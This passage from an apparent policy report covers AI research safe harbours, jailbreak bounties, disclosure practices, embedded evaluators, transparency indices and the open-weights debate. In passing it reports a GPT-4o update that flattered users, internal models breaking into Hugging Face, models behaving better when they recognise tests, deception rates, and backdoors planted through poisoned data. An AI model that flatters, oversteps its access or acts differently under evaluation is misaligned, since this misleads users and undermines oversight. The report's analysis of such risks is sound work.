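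Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tested its systems in good faith and followed its disclosure policy. That policy would normally require researchers to report flaws promptly, respect other users' privacy and keep their findings confidential for a period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to penalise these researchers' accounts, and would offer an appeal and restore any account it had suspended by mistake. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

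Criminals might pretend to be researchers. The legal promise would not help them much, because it depends on what a person did rather than who they claim to be. Someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud would have no protection. The technical promise is harder to keep, since a developer watching an account can't easily tell a tester from an attacker. The proposal therefore suggests that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of their access.

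In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher with embarrassing results had to rely on the company's goodwill. No company can promise immunity from criminal charges. The US Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 of not charging good-faith security researchers, but Ilona Cohen of the bug bounty company HackerOne said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

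Protection has since spread, though unevenly. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the proposal. Cohere allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks but made no explicit legal promise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues collected, 67% of those that mentioned AI had a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of the rest. That works out to roughly 54 of the 264 companies overall, or one in five. A clause may cover only conventional security research, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warned in 2026 that such a clause might not protect people who test for jailbreaks.

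HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith testing of their own AI systems, to waive conflicting terms of service to a limited extent, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. The announcement names Anthropic and others as HackerOne customers but doesn't identify any company that has adopted the new terms. Researchers shouldn't assume that a customer has adopted them until it publishes its acceptance.

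### Bounties and their secrecy terms

Some companies pay for reports of AI flaws. In the study by Piao and colleagues, 33 bounty programmes published what they pay for these reports. Twenty paid the same as for other flaws of similar severity, nine paid more and four paid less. The leading developers' programmes differ in what they cover and in what participants may say afterwards.

| Programme | What it covers | Reward | Terms |
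|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological threat information | Up to $35,000 | Approved applicants, confidentiality agreement |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000, less for partial success | Approved applicants, confidentiality agreement |
| OpenAI, public safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account controls | From $250 | Open to the public, jailbreaks excluded |
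| Google, AI products | Harmful actions by AI, data leaks, model theft | Up to $20,000 | Jailbreaks excluded |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 for cyberattacks | None | Open to anyone, no confidentiality agreement |

Rewards for universal jailbreaks have risen. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in August 2024 and $25,000 in May 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its biology reward to $50,000 and turned a temporary contest into a continuing programme (OpenAI, 2026).

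OpenAI's public safety bounty has paid much less. A few days after it opened in March 2026, DIGIT reported two rewards averaging $500, compared with 417 rewarded reports in OpenAI's older security bounty. By about June, the safety bounty had rewarded six reports, and the average reward over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. This may be because the products have few flaws of the kinds it covers, because few people took part, or because OpenAI judged reports strictly. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI doesn't explain which reports it accepts or rejects.

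The programs that pay the most also have the strictest secrecy rules. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants may say that they took part but may not disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Both companies also decide how serious a jailbreak is, using criteria that applicants can't see in advance. Because of the secrecy rules, a participant who thinks the company underrated a finding can't show the evidence to anyone else.

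It is reasonable to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed, since someone could use a published universal jailbreak immediately, but permanent secrecy mainly protects the company's reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that agreements with researchers should keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want exceptions that let researchers tell governments and other affected developers about flaws.

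Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks already works more like this. Anthropic opened it after the Fable 5 shutdown, alongside a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, and may report the same jailbreak to its competitors. But the programme offers no money and covers only cyberattacks. A researcher who finds a biological jailbreak must still sign the confidentiality agreement to report it formally to Anthropic.

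### Sharing between developers

If a jailbreak reported to one developer also works on its competitors' models, the competitors need to know. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, runs the main arrangement for sharing this information. In June 2026 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director's congressional testimony (Meserole, 2026).

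Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes the agreement that member companies signed in March 2025 to share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures.

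Longpre, Zhu and colleagues nevertheless found little evidence that developers pass outsiders' reports to competitors. Both accounts may be right, because private exchanges leave little public evidence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for figures on how much members use the arrangement. Developers outside the Forum, including xAI and Z.AI, can't rely on it for warnings. A researcher bound by one company's bounty agreement may not be free to warn them either.

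Companies also have legal reasons to say little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone prove negligence, which gives a developer a reason not to acknowledge a report at all. Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer legal protections for sharing information and suggests that developers voluntarily brief governments on new threats and early test results.

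Barton-Cooper and Gleave would prefer an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would take reports year-round, rate them by one public standard, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Once an embargo ended, it would help the finder publish and would pay them a reward from a fund provided by the developers. FLARE-AI could provide the report form and deliver the reports, but the clearinghouse would also need experts who could safely check dangerous answers, and developers willing to accept ratings they didn't control.

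### Does publishing flaws help attackers?

A published jailbreak can help attackers more directly than many published software flaws, because using it may take no more skill than pasting text into a chat window. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their attacks.

Old techniques can also remain useful to attackers. Research by one of the two found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, already public methods. This supports the objection, since those publications gave attackers material. But it suggests that the developers of those two models had not defended them well against known methods, and keeping the next paper secret wouldn't fix that.

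The case for publishing is that it pressures companies to act. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues cite 2010 research that found software companies released patches much faster because of disclosure. There is much less evidence for AI. Piao and colleagues recount how Boucher and others told the makers of several commercial language systems about an attack that used invisible characters. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies had not fixed the problem at the time. Private warnings don't always work, but nobody has measured how much faster AI developers respond when they expect publication. The proposed clearinghouse would help by publishing how long each developer takes to fix reported jailbreaks.

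A researcher who finds a flaw in a hosted model can reduce the danger by agreeing on a deadline with the developer and then publishing the result without prompts that people could copy. With open weights, unfixed copies stay in use, so details that would let someone repeat a dangerous attack may need to stay private much longer.

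## Model documentation and outside evaluators

People who test a hosted model know little about how it was made beyond what its developer tells them. Developers publish some of this information in documents that accompany a model. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began letting small teams of outside specialists work inside the companies, examine confidential material and publish their conclusions.

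### From model cards to system cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that every trained model come with a short "model card" describing the model's intended uses, the data used to train and test it, and its accuracy for different groups of people. One of their sample cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, broke down errors by age and gender.

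That format suited programs with a single task. A language model has many uses, and its behaviour also depends on the filters and instructions around it. In 2023, OpenAI published a "system card" for GPT-4 covering the model's risks, tests and safeguards. Other developers now publish similar documents, some over 100 pages long. OpenAI says it has also supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these tests covered deception, hacking, laboratory planning and the ability to work alone for long periods.

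Much of what OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5 in August 2025 is impossible for an outsider to check.

| Subject | What OpenAI disclosed | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A few general sentences about public, partner and user material | Almost nothing |
| Number of parameters, computing power | Nothing | Nothing |
| Public tests | Scores | The scores, by repeating the tests on the hosted model |
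| Deception in typical ChatGPT conversations | 2.1% of reasoning answers, compared with 4.8% for o3 | Nothing, because the conversations are private |
| Working alone | An outside estimate that it completes half of software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 17 minutes | The evaluator's own report on its method |

The outside estimate came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. More recent cards raise the same difficulty. For the July 2026 card on GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluation company Apollo Research tested the model for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. *Scheming research* reports that the company compared Sol with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release versions. The pre-release versions were never public, so other researchers can't repeat that comparison.

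Model cards usually describe a model at launch, but a hosted model can change afterwards. Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks* criticises an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI shipped with only brief release notes, which described the model as more intuitive and better at guiding conversations. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered its users.

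In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from general sale. Readers had to take more of the card on trust than usual, because most of them could not run even the public tests on the model.

### Scoring companies on disclosure

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton created the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023 to compare what companies disclose. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point, that cover how a company builds a model, how the model works and how people use it. The highest scores among the first ten companies ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

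The December 2025 edition scored 13 companies. Seven of them submitted reports on their main models, and the index team prepared reports for the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). IBM scored highest with 95 points, while Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14 each. Stanford HAI found that these two companies shared no information about their training data, their models' risks or what they did to reduce those risks.

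Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher for transparency than the rest. They averaged about five times as many points on matters such as data and computing power, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

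The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and new companies. The two lowest scorers explain only some of it, since the other 11 companies still averaged about 45:

(13 × 40 − 2 × 14) / 11 ≈ 44.7

A more basic criticism is that the index counts disclosures without checking whether they are true. A company that published a wrong figure for its energy use would get the same point as one that published the right figure. The index therefore measures how much a company discloses, and someone with access to the company's records has to judge whether those disclosures are accurate.

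A statement can also be defensible but leave out important doubts. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR was able to read. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

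### What the law requires developers to publish

Three sets of rules now cover safety documents, in addition to the laws on training-data summaries. Under each set, some information becomes public and more sensitive material goes to officials.

| Rules | Published | Sent to officials | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Serious incidents, and summaries of risks from models used inside the company | In force since January 2026 |
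| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework and similar disclosures | Serious incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | Full frameworks and model reports, serious incidents | Voluntary, but regulators have been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2026 |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Their report on a new model must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

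The law also addresses the main weakness of the transparency index by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. California's attorney general would also need evidence from inside the company to show that a statement was false, and the law protects employees who report such problems.

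California normally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York, whose law otherwise follows California's closely, will give them 72 hours. Neither state requires developers to hire an outside evaluator. Under the EU code, developers are expected to have models with systemic risk independently evaluated, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

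### Moving evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to get a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do harm while the company is still using it internally, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual.

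In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work. Anthropic is also using the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

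OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that studies the calculations inside models).

| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Six staff with access similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require redactions in set categories |
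| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine human control during training, testing and internal use | Six staff for four months, with selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run | Versions of the model from during the run, records of its behaviour and monitoring | Independent publication, subject to redactions |
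| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, including their unedited reasoning | A report with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training | Models' internal calculations | Mainly advice to OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. Under Anthropic's arrangement, METR's first major report came out a week after the work ended.

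Anthropic's and OpenAI's redaction terms differ. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic decides whether a passage falls within one of the agreed redaction categories. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms with Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

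Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's limits. OpenAI must approve the staff and any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because the main reason for putting evaluators inside a company is to examine models before they are released.

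Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work for OpenAI, which had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's findings could still make OpenAI's models safer, but its advice to OpenAI's researchers tells the public much less than an assessment written for publication would.

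### METR's first report from inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's estimate, published on 5 November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees about 15 times and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

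METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

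METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to list, in general terms, the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

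That is a reasonable motive for secrecy, especially if faster AI development is a danger. But METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who see only METR's interpretation can't judge whether they would have reached the same one. A second evaluator with the same access could at least show whether specialists agree.

### Can an evaluator that needs permission be independent?

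Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that rules like those for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

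In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the survey behind it. Yet Anthropic gave METR much deeper access a few months later. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed another part of Anthropic's work. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions. METR also found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, according to its *Updates*, and later did the same at OpenAI with the research group Redwood Research.

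Money is a smaller problem than access. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it free use of their models. But it needs the companies' cooperation for most of its work. Of the 15 model evaluations listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 were partnerships with developers, and the other three covered open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required approval of its GPT-5 report before publication.

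An evaluator in this position can reach an honest conclusion that the developer dislikes, as METR did in May. The harder problem is that an evaluator may ask gentler questions for fear that the developer won't renew their agreement, without anyone outside noticing. Publishing refused requests, as Transluce plans to do, makes some of that pressure visible, but it doesn't help if the evaluator never makes the request.

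Besides access, outside evaluators need skill and consistent methods. Irene Solaiman, now Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that reviewers need expertise in the particular system and that results are hard to compare when every evaluator works differently.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners have a legal right of access that a bank can't revoke if it dislikes their findings. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Giving AI evaluators a similar legal right would prevent developers from ending an assessment, but lawmakers would still have to decide who chooses the evaluators and who rules on redactions.

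## Does openness build trust and innovation?

When a few embedded evaluators examine a model in private, everyone else has to rely on their judgement. Supporters of openness would rather let anyone examine it. They argue that publishing a model lets outsiders study it, reuse it and find its faults, and that once someone fixes those faults, people have good reason to trust the model and build on it. There is plenty of evidence that people reuse open models, less that outsiders can find the most serious faults, and little that anyone can fix those faults for good. None of the main studies of adoption measures trust.

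### Who studies and reuses open models

Open weights let more people test a model, look for vulnerabilities and improve it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Tse and colleagues point out that some safety research can't be done without open weights. Zou and colleagues, for example, used experiments on open models to develop the attack strings they then used against closed ones.

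Nobody seems to have counted how much safety research uses open models, but Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, did so for science as a whole. Dunivin searched 21 million papers and found 157,446 that used language models rather than just mentioning them. The trained classifiers that made this distinction were about 89% accurate. Among the 2026 papers that used only one family of models, 44.0% used an open-weight family. Among those that used several, often to compare them, 87.2% included at least one open-weight family.

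Cost, performance, language and local availability probably explain much of scientists' choice of models, so the growth doesn't show that they have come to value openness. Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices in papers that used a single model family, while the share of those papers using Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026. After adjusting for factors such as research field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China.

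Downloads have grown even faster. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face. Their total downloads rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later, including 1.15 billion for Chinese models and 723 million for American ones. But Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download, so a test program that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a model once and runs it for thousands of employees adds one.

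In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) counted downloads more strictly, including at most one per user per model each day. Their data covered 851,000 models of all kinds and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. They also checked whether the developers of the most popular models disclosed available training data. Models whose developers did so accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

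People are reusing open models more while getting less material to examine. Alibaba's Qwen had 942 million downloads by March 2026, by far the most of any model family, but Alibaba doesn't publish the training data. By contrast, Ai2 released *Olmo 3* (2025) with its training data, code, logs, intermediate checkpoints and testing tools.

### The savings users pass up

Many customers have paid for closed models even when cheaper open models were nearly as good. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, tried to estimate the cost of that preference using data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models and handled just under 1% of the market. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned more than 95% of the revenue, although they cost about six times as much as open models. Their average advantage on benchmarks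 was only about 10%, and open models usually caught up within three to six months.

Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which a customer had used a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks, then calculated what customers would have saved by switching. On OpenRouter, the savings for 2025 would have been $104 million to $146 million, or 57% to 80% of everything customers spent there. To estimate savings for the whole market, the researchers applied similar proportions to three estimates of its size, ranging from $35.1 billion to $60.4 billion. The results ran from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion, and their preferred figure was $24.8 billion, about 70% of the smallest market estimate.

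This is an estimate of forgone savings under strong assumptions. It assumes that benchmark scores fully measure quality, and it extends the behaviour of 1% of the market to the rest. OpenRouter's customers may also be unusual. Nagle told MIT Sloan that the service attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models. The calculation leaves out fine-tuned models and models that people run on their own computers, so it misses some of the main benefits of openness. Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

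Nagle and Yue couldn't tell why customers paid more for closed models. They suggest several possible reasons: the difficulty of switching, a reluctance to use foreign models, and brand or trust. If trust played a part, it favoured the closed models, which is the opposite of what we would expect if openness built trust.

Customers' habits have changed since then. In June 2026 the investor Tunguz reported that open models accounted for 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter that could be classed as open or closed. Tokens give an incomplete picture of spending, though. If closed models still cost six times as much, their 30.9% of tokens would bring in about 73% of the revenue:

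(30.9 × 6) / (30.9 × 6 + 69.1) ≈ 0.73

Financial markets provide another indirect measure. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields on US government bonds typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of a closed model and rose by about as much around the release of an open one. This suggests that investors expect the two kinds of release to affect the economy differently, but it doesn't show whether they trust either kind.

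Papers, downloads, tokens and bond yields are indirect measures of trust because they record what people did, and someone may use a model because it is free even if they don't trust it. A direct test would give people the same model but different amounts of information about it, then measure how much they relied on its answers and whether they were right to.

### What outsiders can check

In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) argue that the open-source programmers' saying that every bug is easy to find if enough people look doesn't apply to language models. They argue that this is true even when the developer publishes the weights, the data and the whole training process. They reviewed existing research to compare what users have to take on trust with open-source software and with open language models.

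| | Closed model | Fully open model | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users take on trust | Nearly everything, including that the service runs the advertised model | That the published data and training process produced the weights, and that the data hides nothing malicious | Little in principle, if many people have reviewed the code |
| What users can check | The model's answers and its scores on public tests | Also the data, the training code and the weights | The code, and whether it produces the program they run |
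| What a dishonest developer has to do | Avoid suspicious behaviour in use and in audits | Also hide the tampering in published files | Make malicious code look harmless to reviewers |

People write software to be readable, and a computer can turn the same code into the same program every time with little computation. But nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights, and its training data is too large to inspect closely. A few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger activates. Even if outsiders found the documents, they would struggle to show whether the developer had planted them or collected them from a website somebody else had poisoned.

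Outsiders can't easily confirm that the published data produced the published weights either. Training the same model twice gives slightly different weights, and few organisations could afford to repeat the training. Researchers have developed a method for verifying training that works on models with about a billion parameters, but it isn't yet efficient enough for the largest models. Another approach runs the training inside protected hardware that certifies what happened. This has so far worked only for small models and fine-tuning, and users have to trust the hardware's maker instead of the developer.

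These difficulties arise mainly when a developer sets out to deceive. Full openness is more useful for catching honest mistakes, such as benchmark questions that ended up in the training data or the illegal images in LAION-5B. Zingg and colleagues accept that even a small risk of discovery might discourage cheating, but they warn that publishing everything can give users a false sense of security.

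### Finding a fault without fixing it

Repair is the weakest step in the chain. Zingg and colleagues found no fix for language models that is as simple and reliable as a software patch. Safety training and filters give little protection once people have the weights, so a lasting repair would probably require retraining the model, which few users can afford. Attackers can also study the weights to design better attacks.

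Closed models get some of the safety benefit of openness. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that closed developers often adopt safety techniques first developed on open models, while the techniques for protecting open models remain immature. A company that hosts its model can use an outsider's discovery to protect all its customers at once. Openness can therefore make AI safer overall without making open models much safer.

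### The July 2026 open letter

The argument about openness became a policy dispute in July 2026, when the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) traces the renewed concern to the release of Kimi K3, a free model that rivalled the best American ones. Fortune (2026) reports that on 24 July a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter defending open weights.

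The version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on Nvidia's website has 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Microsoft's version (2026) listed more than 270 by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

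The signatories expect open weights to lower prices by increasing competition among model developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud computing and applications. They think open weights also give customers more control, because an organisation can keep its data, adapt the model and avoid depending on one supplier. They argue that open weights improve security, since defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and many teams can look for vulnerabilities. Relying on a few closed models, they say, creates "single points of failure" that can break in ways outsiders can't see.

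They concede that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Still, they ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to help start-ups and researchers get computing power and shared datasets.

Good evidence supports the claim about prices. Nagle and Yue attribute the low cost of open models to competition among the many companies that host them. The claim about control is also sound for customers with the staff and hardware to use that control. The security claim relies on the comparison with open-source software that Zingg and colleagues reject, and the evidence from real incidents is mixed. Hugging Face's team used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in when closed models refused, but Britain's cyber security agency has linked cheap open models to the recent rise in attacks.

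Forlini doubts that principle was the signatories' main motive. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, and software companies such as Replit, which build on other developers' models, gain from lower prices. OpenAI, which had just been through the government's review of GPT-5.6, may have wanted to discourage further intervention. These interests don't make the claims false, and companies that sell access to closed models have interests too.

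### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei answered for Anthropic three days later. He opposed a ban and described open models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like Anthropic from competition but hardly affect criminals, who are unlikely to run legitimate American businesses. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

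The disagreement is about security. Amodei rejected the idea that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". The main example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. Giving every defender the same model wouldn't remove that difference in speed.

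Anthropic therefore wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Anthropic also proposes tighter controls on chips for China and action against large-scale distillation, in which one company trains its model on the answers of another company's model. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a normal technique, though they accept targeted rules against unlawful copying.

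Testing can show what a model could do for an attacker, including after malicious fine-tuning, but not who will benefit more from a release, because that also depends on how quickly hospitals, software maintainers and governments put defences in place. Regulators would have to weigh test results against the likely pace of that work. They would also have to decide how capable a model must be before testing becomes compulsory, and who pays when a small developer can't afford a worst-case test.

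The government has so far done neither what the ban's supporters wanted nor what Anthropic asked for. In August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt even from the voluntary review. By November, officials were discussing whether to require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Such a rule would discourage customers from using Chinese models, however much their developers had published.

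### Does openness spread power?

David Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker have argued that opening models leaves power with the largest technology companies. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, relays the criticism that these companies take advantage of software and data that others created and shared. They may then present themselves as open to look more ethical, while keeping control of what matters. Meta, for example, gave away Llama while reportedly spending $60 billion to $65 billion on infrastructure and other capital projects, an amount that almost nobody who downloaded the model could match.

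Foster is also critical of the large companies but thinks others can gain from their rivalry. Companies open their models partly to win users from each other, and even a partly open model can help smaller firms cut costs and learn skills. In time, some of those firms may be able to compete.

Download figures partly support each side. Longpre and colleagues found that Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022. Their share then fell sharply, while the share of developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half. Many of these developers adapt or compress other people's models. But Qwen has since taken the lead. In February 2026 it had 153.6 million downloads, more than twice as many as the next eight major developers combined, according to Lambert and Brand. The release of a new Qwen model that month probably exaggerated its lead.

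Neither study covers who owns the chips and data centres. A start-up that downloads free weights may still run them on Nvidia's processors in a data centre owned by Amazon or Microsoft, and all three companies signed the July letter. Widder, West and Whittaker's criticism is therefore convincing about hardware. It is less convincing about models, because a customer who dislikes one host can take the same open model to another, but can't do that with a model that only its developer offers.

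### Misleading claims to be open

A developer that publishes only weights and calls the model "open source" gets some of the credit for openness without the scrutiny. The law may encourage this. Zingg and colleagues point out that anyone can search a published dataset for copyrighted books or personal information and use what they find in a lawsuit. A developer that keeps its data secret is harder to sue, even if it used the same books. Fear of legal trouble has already led developers to publish less training data.

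Misleading labels do the most harm to users who need what the developer didn't release. A hospital that wants to check whether a model learned from private records may choose one described as open, then discover that it can't see the training data. A company that only wants a cheaper chatbot may be fine with just the weights, so the label makes little difference to it. Both would benefit if developers listed exactly what they had published. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) recommends using the Model Openness Framework for this, as a shared way to describe degrees of openness rather than a pass-or-fail test.

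### Openness and the pace of competition

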